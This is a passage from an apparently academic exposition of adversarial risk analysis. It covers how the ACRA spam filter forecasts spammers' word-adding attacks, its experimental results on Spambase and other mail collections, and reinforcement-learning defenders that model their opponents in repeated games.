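To replace the assumed 80% with a forecast, the defender has to look at the attacker's decision. He has a malicious object x and a list of possible attacks, one of which is to do nothing. For each attack a, he has some idea of the probability that she will label the result malicious. He may be unsure of this probability, but his expected utility depends only on its mean, P_a. The attack is then worth

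u_A(caught, a) P_a + u_A(missed, a) (1 − P_a)

to him, and he chooses the attack for which this is highest.

The defender knows neither the attacker's utilities nor P_a, so she gives each a probability distribution. This makes the optimal attack random, and the missing weight p(x→x') is the probability that the best attack on x produces x'.

Naveiro and colleagues build the attacker's utility from three uncertain quantities. The first is his gain when the defender misses a malicious object. They give this gain a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and lets the defender set its mean and variance separately. His loss when she catches him has another gamma distribution, with the sign reversed. He gains nothing from innocent objects, however she labels them.

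The second quantity is the cost B of carrying out the attack, which they subtract from the gain Y. The third is the attacker's attitude to risk. They assume that he is risk prone, meaning that he prefers a gamble to receiving its average value for certain, and give him the utility

u_A = exp(ρ (Y − B)),

where the coefficient ρ has a uniform distribution over some positive range. A higher ρ means a stronger taste for risk.

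In their spam experiments, the attacker gains 5 on average from a delivered message and loses 5 on average from a blocked one, both with a variance of 0.01. (They list the gamma parameters as 2,500 and 0.002, which give this mean and variance if the second parameter is a scale, although their general formulas treat it as a rate.) The cost of adding a word lies between 0.4 and 0.6, as does ρ.

With these numbers, the attacker's risk attitude has a large effect. At ρ = 0.5, he values a coin toss between winning 5 and losing 5 as much as a certain gain of about 3.6. Adding a word lowers his payoff by 0.5, which reduces his utility by 22% whatever the outcome. He therefore adds the word only if it raises his chance of delivery by at least 28% of its current value, for example from 10% to 13% or from 70% to 90%. This makes him more willing to add words to messages he expects the filter to stop.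 A risk-neutral attacker would add the word for a gain of five percentage points in either case.

*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* uses a simpler attacker, who loses nothing by altering a message. His utility is 0 if the message is caught and 1 if it is missed, so he always chooses the version that he thinks the defender is least likely to flag. The defender has fewer distributions to specify because the sizes of his gains and his attitude to risk no longer matter. However, she also has less reason to expect him to leave a message unaltered when altering it would help him only slightly.

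### What the attacker believes about detection

The attacker's belief about detection, P_a, is the hardest element to specify. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) also call it delicate in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*. A defender may know roughly what spam earns and what it costs to send, but to specify P_a she has to judge how the attacker expects her to decide.

To work out his chance of being caught, the attacker would have to solve the defender's problem. He would need estimates of how common spam is, what each class looks like, and how much each kind of error harms her. He would also need her forecast of his attacks, since her decision rule uses it, and this leads to the regress of beliefs about beliefs described earlier.

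Naveiro and colleagues stop it at the first stage with a heuristic. They assume that the attacker's estimate is close to r, the probability that x' is malicious according to a defender who knows that she has an adversary:

r = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

Here p₁ is the total probability of all the malicious originals that could have led to x', and p₂ is the probability of the innocent ones. Each malicious original counts in full, as if the attacker were certain to turn it into x'. This ends the regress because r no longer includes a forecast of the attacker's choice.

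In the two-word example, consider a spammer whose message contains only "free". If he leaves it unchanged, the possible malicious originals are spam with only "free" and spam with neither word, whose probabilities add up to 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32. The innocent probability is 0.06, so r = 0.32/0.38 = 0.84. If he adds "meeting", the possible malicious originals are spam with only "free", only "meeting" or both. Their probabilities also add up to 0.32, but the innocent probability is 0.09, so r = 0.32/0.41 = 0.78. Under the heuristic, the spammer therefore thinks that adding "meeting" lowers his chance of being caught by six percentage points.

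The defender doesn't know that he thinks exactly this, so she draws P_a from a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. For a mean r and a variance v, its two parameters are

δ₁ = ((1 − r)/v − 1/r) r² and δ₂ = δ₁ (1/r − 1).

The variance measures her uncertainty about the attacker's belief. Naveiro and colleagues set this variance to a fraction k of an upper limit, the smaller of r²(1 − r)/(1 + r) and r(1 − r)²/(2 − r). Above this limit, the density would rise to infinity at 0 or 1, which would mean that the attacker tends to be almost certain of the outcome. At k = 0.1, the spammer's belief has a standard deviation of about 0.04 for the original message and 0.06 for the altered one.

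### Counting simulated attacks

The defender can now estimate the attack probabilities by simulation, as in any ARA forecast. For each possible original x, she lists the available attacks, including doing nothing, and finds r and the beta distribution for each attack's result. She then draws the attacker's gains, costs, risk coefficient and beliefs about detection K times, and sets p(x→x') to the share of draws in which the best attack produces x'.

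Naveiro and colleagues used K = 1,000. An attack that is never the best in the simulation gets a probability of zero, which removes the corresponding original from the sum. This may happen by chance if K is small. They suggest adding 1 to the count for each attack and dividing by K plus the number of attacks, so that every original keeps some weight.

The spammer with the "free" message can either leave it unchanged or add "meeting". If alterations cost nothing, he adds "meeting" whenever his sampled probability of detection is lower for the altered message. With k = 0.1, this happens in about 81% of draws, close to the 80% assumed earlier. The simulation also predicts that spammers will almost never add "free" to a message that contains only "meeting", since this would raise r from 0.44 to 0.78.

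The 81% figure depends on the model of the attacker. With the costs and gains from the spam experiments, held at their middle values, the same spammer adds the word in only about 58% of draws, because the improvement is often too small to justify the cost. The defender blocks the email with both words in either case. At 81% she would deliver mail that contains only "free", but 58% is below the second switching point of 0.75, so she continues to block it. Including a small cost therefore changes how she treats this mail, which makes up 30% of undisguised mail.

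The heuristic for r is also questionable because it equates the probability that a message is spam with the probability that the defender will label it spam. A defender with a fixed threshold always gives the same message the same label, so the second probability is 0 or 1. If she blocks everything that is more likely than not to be spam, she blocks the message whether it scores 0.84 or 0.78, and a spammer who knew her rule would have no reason to add the word. The heuristic fits an attacker who doesn't know the threshold and treats a lower score as safer.

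The formula for r also leaves out the defender's utilities. A filter tuned strongly to avoid blocking legitimate mail lets more spam through, and an observant spammer would notice, but his assumed belief stays the same. Raising the variance k spreads his belief more widely around r without moving the mean.

Gallego and colleagues keep the beta distribution but choose its mean differently. They take the plausible originals of x', use the ordinary classifier to compute the label probabilities for each, and average the results. The average can weight all originals equally or give more weight to those closer to x'. This version needs only a classifier that produces probabilities, not a separate model of what each class looks like. The attacker's belief is still based on the defender's estimates.

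### The assumptions ACRA depends on

ACRA needs p(x|+) and p(x|−), so it works only with generative classifiers. Rios Insua and colleagues call this a main limitation, because the usual choice, naive Bayes, ignores correlations between features. This may matter more for ACRA than for an ordinary filter, which evaluates only the message it received, because ACRA must also estimate how common each hypothetical original is. If "free" almost always appears with "offer" in spam, naive Bayes will overestimate how often spam contains one without the other, and the sum will include originals that spammers rarely write. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest replacing naive Bayes with a neural generative model. Later work extended the defence to discriminative classifiers.

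ACRA also handles only two classes. With more classes, the defender would need a sum for every class that attackers alter, and would have to specify which wrong labels each attacker wants. A common shortcut splits a multi-class problem into several two-class problems, but Naveiro and colleagues warn that an adversary could easily exploit this.

The training data must be clean, which rules out poisoning. The spam in them must also predate the disguise the defender is trying to anticipate. If spammers had already been adding "meeting" when she collected her data, an ordinary filter would have learned the 0.232 in the first table directly, and applying the forecast to those data would count some of the disguised messages twice. ACRA is therefore most useful before examples of a new attack reach the training set.

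ACRA also assumes that only malicious objects change. Senders of legitimate mail rewrite their messages to get past filters too, and Brückner and Scheffer's game allowed for this. One could extend the formula by replacing p(x'|−) with a second sum over innocent originals, each weighted by the probability that someone turns it into x'. The defender would then need a model of why anyone alters innocent objects, since ACRA's attacker gains nothing from them. Naveiro and colleagues also leave out accidental changes and multiple attackers.

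Finally, attacks in the model are deterministic, so the defender is uncertain about which attack the opponent will choose but not about what it will do to the object. This is reasonable for adding a word to an email, but less so for putting a sticker on a road sign, because the image that reaches the classifier also depends on the light and the camera angle. To cover such cases, the defender would need a probability distribution over the results of each attack. In 2025, Arce and colleagues replaced the separate attack probabilities with an adversarial channel, a single distribution p(x'|x) over the inputs x' that an attacker might produce from a clean input x.

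## What the spam-filter experiments showed

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, from the machine-learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Each of the 54 features records whether an email contains a particular word. In each of 100 runs, they trained on a random 75% of the emails and tested on the rest, then averaged the results across runs.

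The baseline was naive Bayes. ACRA also used naive Bayes to estimate how common spam is and what undisguised mail looks like, so the two filters differed only in ACRA's forecast of what the spammer would do. Naveiro and colleagues tried four utility functions. The first gives 1 for a correct label and 0 for an error. The other three use the earlier payoffs, with −2, −5 or −10 for blocking a legitimate email.

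The experiments used a simulated spammer, who either left each spam message in the test set unchanged or added one word to it, whichever gave him the higher expected utility. Naveiro and colleagues call him a worst-case adversary because he knows the true value of the detection probability that ACRA's defender has to guess.

### The main results and a misprint

The table gives the results for the first utility function. The naive Bayes figures on clean mail come from Rios Insua and colleagues, and the ACRA figures are for low uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs (k = 0.1).

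| Filter | Mail | Accuracy | Share of legitimate mail blocked | Share of spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | clean | 0.886 | 0.068 (printed as 0.680) | 0.19 |
| Naive Bayes | attacked | 0.761 | 0.068 (printed as 0.680) | 0.50 |
| ACRA | attacked | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.177 |

Adding one word raised the share of spam that naive Bayes missed from 19% to 50%. The effect varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

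Naveiro and colleagues print 0.680 as the false positive rate of naive Bayes, which is the share of legitimate mail it blocks. Rios Insua and colleagues repeat the figure, and so does Naveiro Flores (2020), in *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático*, the doctoral thesis of ACRA's first author. It can't be right. Legitimate emails make up 2,788 of the 4,601, or 60.6%, so

accuracy = 1 − 0.606 × (false positive rate) − 0.394 × (share of spam missed).

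The false positive rate of 0.680 for naive Bayes appears to be a misprint for 0.068, which would mean the filter blocked about one legitimate email in fifteen, rather than two in three. On clean mail, a rate of 0.680 would give an accuracy of 1 − 0.412 (blocked legitimate mail) − 0.075 (missed spam) = 0.513, far below the reported 0.886. The reported accuracies imply rates of 0.065 for clean mail and 0.069 for attacked mail. The two should be equal, since the spammer never alters legitimate mail, and 0.068 fits both to within rounding. A later table in the ACRA paper gives 0.066 for the same collection, and the axis of the false-positive plot in the thesis stops at 0.08.

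With the corrected figure, ACRA cuts false alarms by a factor of about 3.6, rather than the 36 that the printed figure implies.

### Two added words, three collections

Naveiro and colleagues then let the spammer add up to two words and used two more collections. Enron-Spam contains mail from employees of the energy company Enron, and Ling-Spam comes from the linguistics mailing list that Dalvi and colleagues had used. To save time, ACRA sampled half as many originals for each message as were possible. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a filter that delivers every message, calculated from the reported error rates.

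| Collection | Naive Bayes, accuracy | ACRA, accuracy | Naive Bayes, spam missed | ACRA, spam missed | Accuracy with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 0.724 | 0.904 | 0.601 | 0.187 | 0.606 |
| Enron-Spam | 0.534 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.305 | 0.745 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.800 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.057 | 0.833 |

On Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam, naive Bayes missed every spam message and blocked some legitimate mail, so it did worse than no filter. ACRA beat both naive Bayes and no filter on all three collections. Its margin over no filter was smallest on Enron-Spam, where it missed 30% of the spam and blocked 13% of the legitimate mail.

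### Why ACRA beat naive Bayes on clean mail

ACRA was more accurate on attacked mail (0.919) than naive Bayes was on unattacked mail (0.886). This seems odd, because an attack should make spam harder to detect.

An average test set has about 1,150 emails, 697 legitimate and 453 spam. On clean mail, naive Bayes blocked about 47 legitimate emails and missed 86 spam messages. On attacked mail, ACRA blocked about 13 legitimate emails and missed 80 spam messages. ACRA made 40 fewer errors, 34 of them on legitimate mail, which was the same in both tests.

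Naveiro and colleagues attribute this to ACRA's forecast of the spammer's behavior. Adding a word takes the spammer little effort, so ACRA predicts that he will nearly always do it and that spam will rarely arrive undisguised. The filter therefore lets through legitimate mail that happens to look like ordinary spam, such as the mail containing only "free" in the two-word example.

They also mention a suggestion from Goodfellow and colleagues that allowing for an adversary acts as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. That explanation makes more sense for a network trained on attacked images than for ACRA, which leaves the trained naive Bayes model as it is and changes only how the defender uses it.

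### Mail that nobody attacked

If ACRA classifies a message as legitimate because a spammer would have disguised it, it should do worse when spammers don't disguise their messages. Naveiro and colleagues didn't test this. They write that ACRA outperforms naive Bayes on both tainted and untainted data, but they ran only naive Bayes on the untainted test set. The experiments in the thesis have the same design.

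ACRA would block 1.9% of legitimate mail whether or not anyone attacked, because the legitimate mail is identical in the two test sets. The published results don't include the share of undisguised spam that ACRA would let through. By the accuracy formula above, ACRA would match naive Bayes's accuracy of 0.886 on clean mail if it missed 26% of that spam. It would probably miss more than the 19% that naive Bayes missed, given how it treats mail that looks like ordinary spam, but these results don't show whether it would miss less than 26%.

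A mail provider would want to know how accurate its filter is when no attack comes, because it faces many spammers at once and some of them send the same crude message for years. In the two-word example, the accuracy of the defender who was surest of an attack dropped from 74% to 55% when no attack came. That example was built to show the effect, and a filter with 54 words has more evidence to use, so the real drop could be much smaller.

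### A spammer with unexpected beliefs

The simulated spammer's knowledge is a worst case for the defender, but he is also unusually easy to forecast. His gain, loss, cost per word and attitude to risk exactly equal the means of the defender's distributions for them, and some of those distributions, such as the one for his gain, are very narrow.

Naveiro and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the spammer's belief about detection differed from what the defender assumed. They compared ACRA with the common-knowledge solution from game theory, in which the defender is certain of the value at the centre of ACRA's beta distribution.

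They varied the spammer's belief in two ways. In one version, they drew it from a beta distribution centred on the assumed value, with a spread set by a parameter k_A. They conceded that this might favour ACRA, which also assumes a beta distribution, so in the other version they added a random number drawn uniformly between −k_A and k_A.

When the spammer's belief was close to the assumed value, the common-knowledge solution and ACRA with a small k did about equally well. ACRA with a large k did worse, because the defender was preparing for behaviour that didn't occur. When the spammer's belief was far from the assumed value, the common-knowledge solution lost accuracy and ACRA stayed more accurate. This pattern appeared in both versions. Across all combinations of k and k_A, ACRA's accuracy stayed above 0.89 with the beta disturbance and above 0.87 with the uniform one, both well above naive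 Bayes's 0.761 in the main experiment.

ACRA improves on the game-theoretic solution mainly when the defender cannot closely predict the spammer's belief. If she can, modelling her uncertainty about that belief helps little, and overstating the uncertainty makes her results somewhat worse.

The accuracy floors are harder to interpret than the comparison between ACRA and the common-knowledge solution. A spammer with a distorted belief is less predictable, but his attacks are also weaker because he sometimes adds a word that doesn't help. This may account for part of ACRA's accuracy against him. The common-knowledge solution faces the same weaker attacks, so this doesn't undermine the comparison.

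Both kinds of disturbance also scatter the belief around the value the defender assumed, so she is roughly right on average, and everything else about the spammer stays as she expects. Suppose each added word really cost him 2 instead of 0.5. With his attitude to risk, he would add a word only if it multiplied his chance of delivery by about 2.7, instead of about 1.28. He would leave many more messages unchanged, and ACRA would again be judging undisguised spam with a forecast that there is hardly any, which hasn't been tested. The test also doesn't cover a spammer who uses a kind of change that the defender hasn't listed.

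### Later defences on the same mail

*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* again used Spambase, with a spammer who could add or delete up to two words. It tested four classifiers, including a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The defence was an extension of ACRA that samples possible original emails and doesn't need a generative classifier. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

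| Classifier | Clean mail | Attacked mail | Attacked mail, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.891 | 0.774 | 0.924 |
| Logistic regression | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.917 |
| Neural network | 0.905 | 0.764 | 0.811 |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.663 | 0.820 |

The random forest was the most accurate of the four classifiers on untampered mail but the least accurate under attack, when it was only about six percentage points more accurate than delivering every message. The defence helped all four. Logistic regression recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy, the random forest a little over half, and the neural network a third.

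A second defence in the same paper, applied during training on an equal mix of clean and attacked messages, gave better results. Logistic regression reached 0.946 on attacked mail, compared with 0.705 without the defence and 0.931 on clean mail. For the neural network, the corresponding figures were 0.960, 0.636 and 0.937.

As before, both defended models did better under attack than the ordinary ones did without an attack, and the paper reports defended accuracy only for attacked mail. It attributes the improvement to the regularising effect. Another possibility is that the attack makes spam easier to recognise. If the spammer always picks the most useful words, the same few words keep turning up in spam, and a model trained on his messages can learn the pattern. Scores for the defended models on clean mail would help to separate the two explanations, since a regulariser should improve those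 as well.

### The cost of considering every original

ACRA is slow because it simulates the spammer's decision many times for every possible original of every incoming message. Naveiro and colleagues put the cost of classifying one message at

K × |X'| × G,

where K is the number of simulated decisions for each original, |X'| is the number of possible originals and G is the cost of simulating one decision. G itself grows with the number of attacks that the spammer has to compare.

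The earlier email with ten dictionary words has 11 possible originals if the spammer can add one word. He has about 46 options for each original, so with K = 1,000 the filter evaluates roughly 500,000 options. If he can add two words, there are 56 possible originals, most with more than 1,000 options, and the total is about 60 million. With no limit on the changes, there would be 2⁵⁴ possible originals.

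The simplest remedy is to rule out attacks that make no sense in the application, for example by assuming that spammers won't change certain words. Naveiro and colleagues also suggest running the full simulation for only some pairs of original and observed messages, then fitting a regression to predict the attack probabilities for the rest. The remedies they tested were sampling, early stopping and parallel computing.

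**Importance sampling.** The filter can estimate the sum over originals from a sample. Drawing messages from the general distribution of spam would waste most of the draws, since few of them could have led to the message at hand. Naveiro and colleagues draw only from the possible originals, in proportion to how common each one is among undisguised spam:

Σₓ p(x→x') p(x|+) ≈ (Q/N) Σₙ p(xₙ→x').

Here N is the number of draws and Q is the combined probability of all the possible originals. In the two-word example, the email with both words has three possible originals, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 among undisguised spam, so Q is 0.8. Three quarters of the draws fall on the message with only "free", where the spammer's choice matters most. The amount of computation falls to K × N × G. The filter still has to add up the probabilities of all the originals to get Q, but each one needs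 only a quick evaluation of the spam model and no simulation of the spammer.

The filter can stop before using all N draws. After each draw, it can update its estimate of the sum and stop as soon as the estimate minus two standard deviations exceeds t, the threshold for flagging the message. Obvious spam takes only a few draws, while messages that never pass this test use all N. The formula that Naveiro and colleagues print for the standard deviation measures the spread of individual draws. The spread of their average is smaller and shrinks as the draws accumulate, so a defender who applies the formula as printed after many draws requires more evidence than she needs.

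The next table shows how much the two remedies lowered accuracy and increased speed for one-word attacks on Spambase. A sample size of 0.5 means half as many draws as there are possible originals. The speed-up is the running time of full ACRA divided by that of the sampled version.

| Sample size | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
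| Full ACRA | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.177 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.912 | 0.032 | 0.174 | 1.31 | 4.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.905 | 0.027 | 0.199 | 2.00 | 5.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.885 | 0.021 | 0.260 | 3.69 | 6.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.841 | 0.016 | 0.370 | not given | not given |

Halving the sample lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. With a quarter of the sample, ACRA's accuracy falls to that of naive Bayes on clean mail, and with a tenth it still beats naive Bayes under attack. These samples are very small; for the email with ten dictionary words, a size of 0.10 means a single draw. Nearly all the lost accuracy comes from missed spam, as expected from a rule that flags a message only when the evidence is clear. The mean speed-up is larger than the median because early stopping makes processing extremely fast for a minority of messages.

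Different processors can compute the terms of the sum at the same time because the terms don't depend on one another. On a 16-core processor with a sample size of 0.5 and no early stopping, the median speed-up was 4.5 and the mean 4.9. Combining this with early stopping requires one machine to check the running total as the others return their results.

### Doing it in one stage

Even with these remedies, ACRA must forecast the attack before choosing a label. Naveiro and colleagues suggest that augmented probability simulation could merge the two stages. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) applies this technique, which dates from the 1990s, to conflicts where one side moves first.

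The trick is to treat the defender's own decision d as if it were random. The analyst builds an artificial distribution over decisions and outcomes s,

π(d, s) ∝ u(d, s) p(s|d),

with the utilities scaled so that none is negative. Summing over the outcomes leaves a distribution over decisions in which each one has a probability proportional to its expected utility. The best decision is therefore the one that comes up most often when the computer samples from π, and the analyst never has to calculate the expected utilities separately.

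If an email is spam with probability 0.7, and a correct label has a utility of 1 and an error 0, the label "spam" would come up in 70% of the draws. If the expected utilities were 0.51 and 0.49, it would take thousands of draws to tell which label was better. Raising the distribution over decisions to a high power increases the difference, and at the hundredth power the better label would come up in 98% of the draws.

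Naveiro Flores devotes a thesis chapter to the technique, applying it to the choice of how much protection to buy against attacks that flood a network with traffic. The defender has many levels to choose from, so a method that concentrates on the promising ones can save a lot of computation. A spam filter chooses between only two labels, and ACRA spends almost all of its computing time forecasting what the spammer will do, so a one-stage method would be worth adopting only if it made that forecasting faster.

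## Learning the attacker's behaviour from repeated encounters, from 2018

In ACRA, the defender uses her own judgement to forecast an attack before seeing one. A defender who meets the same opponent thousands of times can also learn from his behaviour. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018) applied ARA to this situation in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, or state, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the best value available in the next state. This works if an action keeps having the same distribution of results, but an adversary who responds to the agent by changing the rewards or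 the transitions between states makes the agent's earlier experience misleading.

As a formula, the ordinary update is

Q(s, a) := (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate and γ is a discount on later rewards.

### Adding the opponent to the table

Gallego and colleagues' model is the threatened Markov decision process. It consists of:

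- the possible states s;
- the defender's actions a and the opponent's actions b;
- the probability of each next state, given s, a and b;
- the defender's reward r(s, a, b);
- her forecast p(b|s) of the opponent's move in state s.

The defender's table now has an entry for every combination of state, action and opponent's action. After each round she sees what the opponent did and updates the matching entry:

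Q(s, a, b) := (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α ( r(s, a, b) + γ maxₐ′ Σ p(b′|s′) Q(s′, a′, b′) ), where the sum runs over b′.

She has to act before she sees his move, so she averages the entries over her forecast:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(b|s) Q(s, a, b), where the sum runs over b.

She usually takes the action with the highest average, but with a small probability ε she picks an action at random to keep learning about the alternatives.

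The game of Chicken, one of the test cases, shows how the average works. Each cell of the table lists the defender's reward first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defender cooperates | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Defender defects | 1, −2 | −4, −4 |

If the players don't remember earlier rounds, there is only one state, so a player's action doesn't change the value of future rounds. If she thinks her opponent will defect with probability q, cooperating has an expected payoff of −2q in the current round and defecting has one of 1 − 5q, so she should defect if q is below one third.

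Gallego and colleagues proved that the update converges to the right values for a given forecast. A 2026 revision of this work adds that the proof applies only if the opponent's behaviour stays the same. The evidence for opponents who learn comes from experiments.

### Forecasting the next move

The defender's simplest way to forecast her opponent's next move is to count his past moves. She starts with a small count for each possible move, such as 1, and adds 1 whenever he makes that move. If he has cooperated six times and defected twice, her probability that he defects next is 3/10, so in Chicken she defects. If he changes his habits, she can multiply the old counts by a factor such as 0.8 before each addition, which in effect bases the forecast on roughly his last five moves.

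A defender who predicts her opponent's actions by counting his past moves assumes that he doesn't react to her, which makes her a level-1 player. A level-2 defender assumes that he is learning too. She keeps a second table that estimates his Q-values, and updates it with his rewards as if he were forecasting her moves from the frequencies of her past ones. She then predicts that he will usually take the action that looks best in that table. Each further level adds another table, so running time increases steadily. In the 2026 timings, one experiment took 10.9 seconds for ordinary Q-learning and 18.6, 25.7 and 34.5 seconds for levels 1 to 3.

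The second table requires the opponent's rewards. When the defender doesn't know them, the experiments assume that the opponent gains whatever she loses. His aims are therefore an input to the method, and she learns only how he pursues them.

*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) uses a mixture of opponent models for a defender who doesn't know which kind of opponent she faces. The defender runs the models side by side and, after each move, adds one to the count of every model that predicted it. Each model's weight is its share of the total count.

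Weighting each model of the opponent by its number of correct predictions is a cautious form of Bayesian updating, suited to an opponent who may switch type from round to round. If one model predicts 80 of 100 moves correctly and another predicts 60, the better model gets a weight of only 0.57. If the opponent had a single fixed type, and each model gave a probability of 0.9 to the move it predicted, the usual form of Bayes' rule would make the defender practically certain of the better model.

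### Repeated games

Gallego and colleagues first tested the counting defender against an ordinary Q-learner in three repeated two-player games, with 20,000 rounds and ten simulations per game. As a baseline, they replaced the defender with a second ordinary Q-learner. In Chicken, the two ordinary learners kept cycling. The counting defender settled on defection while her opponent gave way, which is the outcome she prefers. In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, the ordinary learners shifted between joint cooperation and joint defection. The counting defender and her opponent converged on cooperation.

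The third game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player is better off defecting whatever the other does. The counting defender reached the equilibrium, in which both defect. She learned faster than her opponent and then stopped changing, which gave him a stable environment to learn in. The improvement was only in stability, since both players would have earned more if both had cooperated.

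Counting the opponent's past moves fails when those moves depend on the defender's own. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies the other player's last move. A defender who only counted how often her opponent defected could not see that he was responding to her own defections, and both players kept defecting. When Gallego and colleagues made the previous round part of the state, she learned to cooperate.

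A more adaptive opponent, the learning algorithm WoLF-PHC, exploited the counting defender in Chicken. A level-2 defender beat it.

### A reward that the opponent moves

The main security experiment uses "friend or foe", an environment from a 2017 collection of safety tests for learning agents. The defender picks one of two boxes, one worth 50 and the other −50, and the opponent decides which is which. The opponent keeps estimating how often the defender picks each box, giving more weight to recent choices, and puts the reward in the box the defender has been choosing less often.

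In a version without movement, run for 5,000 rounds, the ordinary Q-learner ended up with about −20 per round. A level-1 defender who gradually forgot old moves averaged about 0, and a level-2 defender about 40. The level-2 defender wrongly modelled the opponent as a Q-learner, and Gallego Alcalá takes her result as evidence that the method tolerates a wrong model of the opponent. But the error was mild, because the opponent did react to her past choices and try to make her miss, as her model assumed. Changing the assumed size of the opponent's rewards also made little difference, but such a change doesn't affect which box he prefers. No version of the experiment gave the opponent an aim that the defender hadn't expected.

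The ranking held when the defender had to walk to a box and lost 1 for each step, but the level-2 defender's results depended on how much she explored. Across five random seeds per setting, she averaged 46 to 49 when she began with 1% random moves and about 15 when she began with 50%.

Gallego Alcalá also tried stronger opponents. When both sides reasoned at level 2, both chose each box half the time and neither gained. A level-3 defender exploited a level-2 opponent but did badly against a level-1 opponent because she overestimated his foresight. Using a mixture of the two opponent models solved this, and most of the weight went to the correct model.

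In another test, the defender had two units of protection for three sites and faced two attackers, who both attacked wherever they thought she was least likely to defend. A defender who counted the attackers' moves was less exploitable than one who used ordinary Q-learning.

### Comparisons with newer methods

The 2026 revision mainly adds contests with other learning methods. One of these, LOQA (2024), chooses its moves to steer what a Q-learning opponent learns. In Chicken, it kept defecting until the ordinary Q-learner and the level-1 defender gave way, losing 2 per round. The level-2 defender predicted that LOQA would give way, so both sides kept defecting and lost 4. A defender with a mixture of opponent models learned that LOQA would always defect, so it gave way, losing 2.

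The revision concludes that no fixed level is best and that the practical advantage comes from choosing between opponent models. The Chicken results support the first claim better than the second. The mixture did no better than ordinary Q-learning against LOQA, and the revision doesn't report the mixture's results against WoLF-PHC, against which level 2 had won.

The results from Matching Pennies support the mixture more strongly. In this game, the defender wins 1 if the two players' choices match and loses 1 otherwise, and equilibrium play averages 0. The mixture was compared with MBOM, a 2022 method that also mixes models of an opponent at several levels of reasoning.

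| Opponent | Mixture | MBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Simple learner | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Learner who reasons about the defender | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The revision also suggests air combat as a possible application, since the method might help pilots choose their manoeuvres, but its experiments all use small games and grids.

Independent work gives a reason for caution about identifying the opponent's type. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (October 2026) studied pursuers chasing an evader whose level of reasoning was unknown to them. The pursuers had a ready-made response to each level and could switch responses at every step. They got less reward when they estimated the evader's level and played the matching response than when they used a selector trained directly on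 reward. Better training of the level estimator narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and the reward-trained selector often picked a response that didn't match the evader's true level.

The best response to the most likely type of attacker can earn less on average than another response. Suppose response A earns 10 against level 1 and −30 against level 2, while response B earns 5 against either. If level 1 has a probability of 0.6, A earns −6 on average and B earns 5. A defender in a threatened Markov decision process avoids this mistake if she averages over the types instead of acting on the most likely one. Kalanther and colleagues point out that switching responses in mid-chase leads to situations that none of the responses was trained on. Averaging doesn't remove this problem.

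### Acting in the environment and falsifying the data

Rios Insua and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they can influence. A "data-fiddler" alters the data that the defender sees, as a fraudster does by splitting a large payment into small ones. A "structural" attacker changes the underlying process. A "parallel" attacker makes his own decisions alongside the defender's, and the results depend on both, as when a rival cuts his prices when she cuts hers.

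The opponents in the matrix games are parallel attackers. The attacker in "friend or foe" also controls where the reward is, but he actually moves it, and the defender gets a true record of what happened. No opponent in these experiments falsifies the state she observes, the reward she records or the log of his past moves. A false log would corrupt the counts she uses to forecast his moves, so the results don't show how well she would do against poisoning.

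The method also assumes that the defender eventually sees the attacker's actions and, for level 2, his rewards or a good substitute. The 2026 revision argues that security teams often get this information afterwards from intrusion logs, forensic traces and incident reports. This is plausible for an investigated break-in, but a mail provider may never find out which delivered messages were spam or what the spammer earned from them.

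### What altered inputs reveal about the attacker

A classifier's defender typically has only the altered inputs as evidence about the attacker. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) investigates how much she can infer from them. Its method, first released in March 2026, tries to estimate the quantities that an ARA defender has to supply from judgement, though it isn't based on ARA. It describes an attacker by his knowledge (what he believes the defender's model to be), his capability (which changes he can make) and his objective (which errors he wants).

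For a linear model, the attacker picks the change δ that maximises

(Mδ)ᵀ W (Mδ), subject to δᵀ C δ ≤ c.

M contains the model's weights as the attacker believes them to be, W is how much he values moving each output, and C sets how much each change counts towards his limit, c. The original input x doesn't appear, so the best change is the same for every input. The defender therefore learns no more from watching him attack a hundred inputs than from watching him attack one.

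Choi and colleagues prove that a single attack on a linear model doesn't identify the attacker, because whichever two of the three components are fixed, some choice of the third makes the observed attack optimal. Part of the proof requires M to be invertible. For capability, the proof sets the attacker's costs equal to his gains, so every attack that uses up his budget, including the observed one, is equally good for him.

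The same ambiguity can arise without any ties. Suppose a spammer changes feature 1 twice as much as feature 2. He may believe that the filter gives feature 1 twice the weight and that both features take equal effort to change, or he may believe that the weights are equal and find that feature 1 takes half the effort. With suitable limits on total effort, spammers of either kind make exactly the same change.

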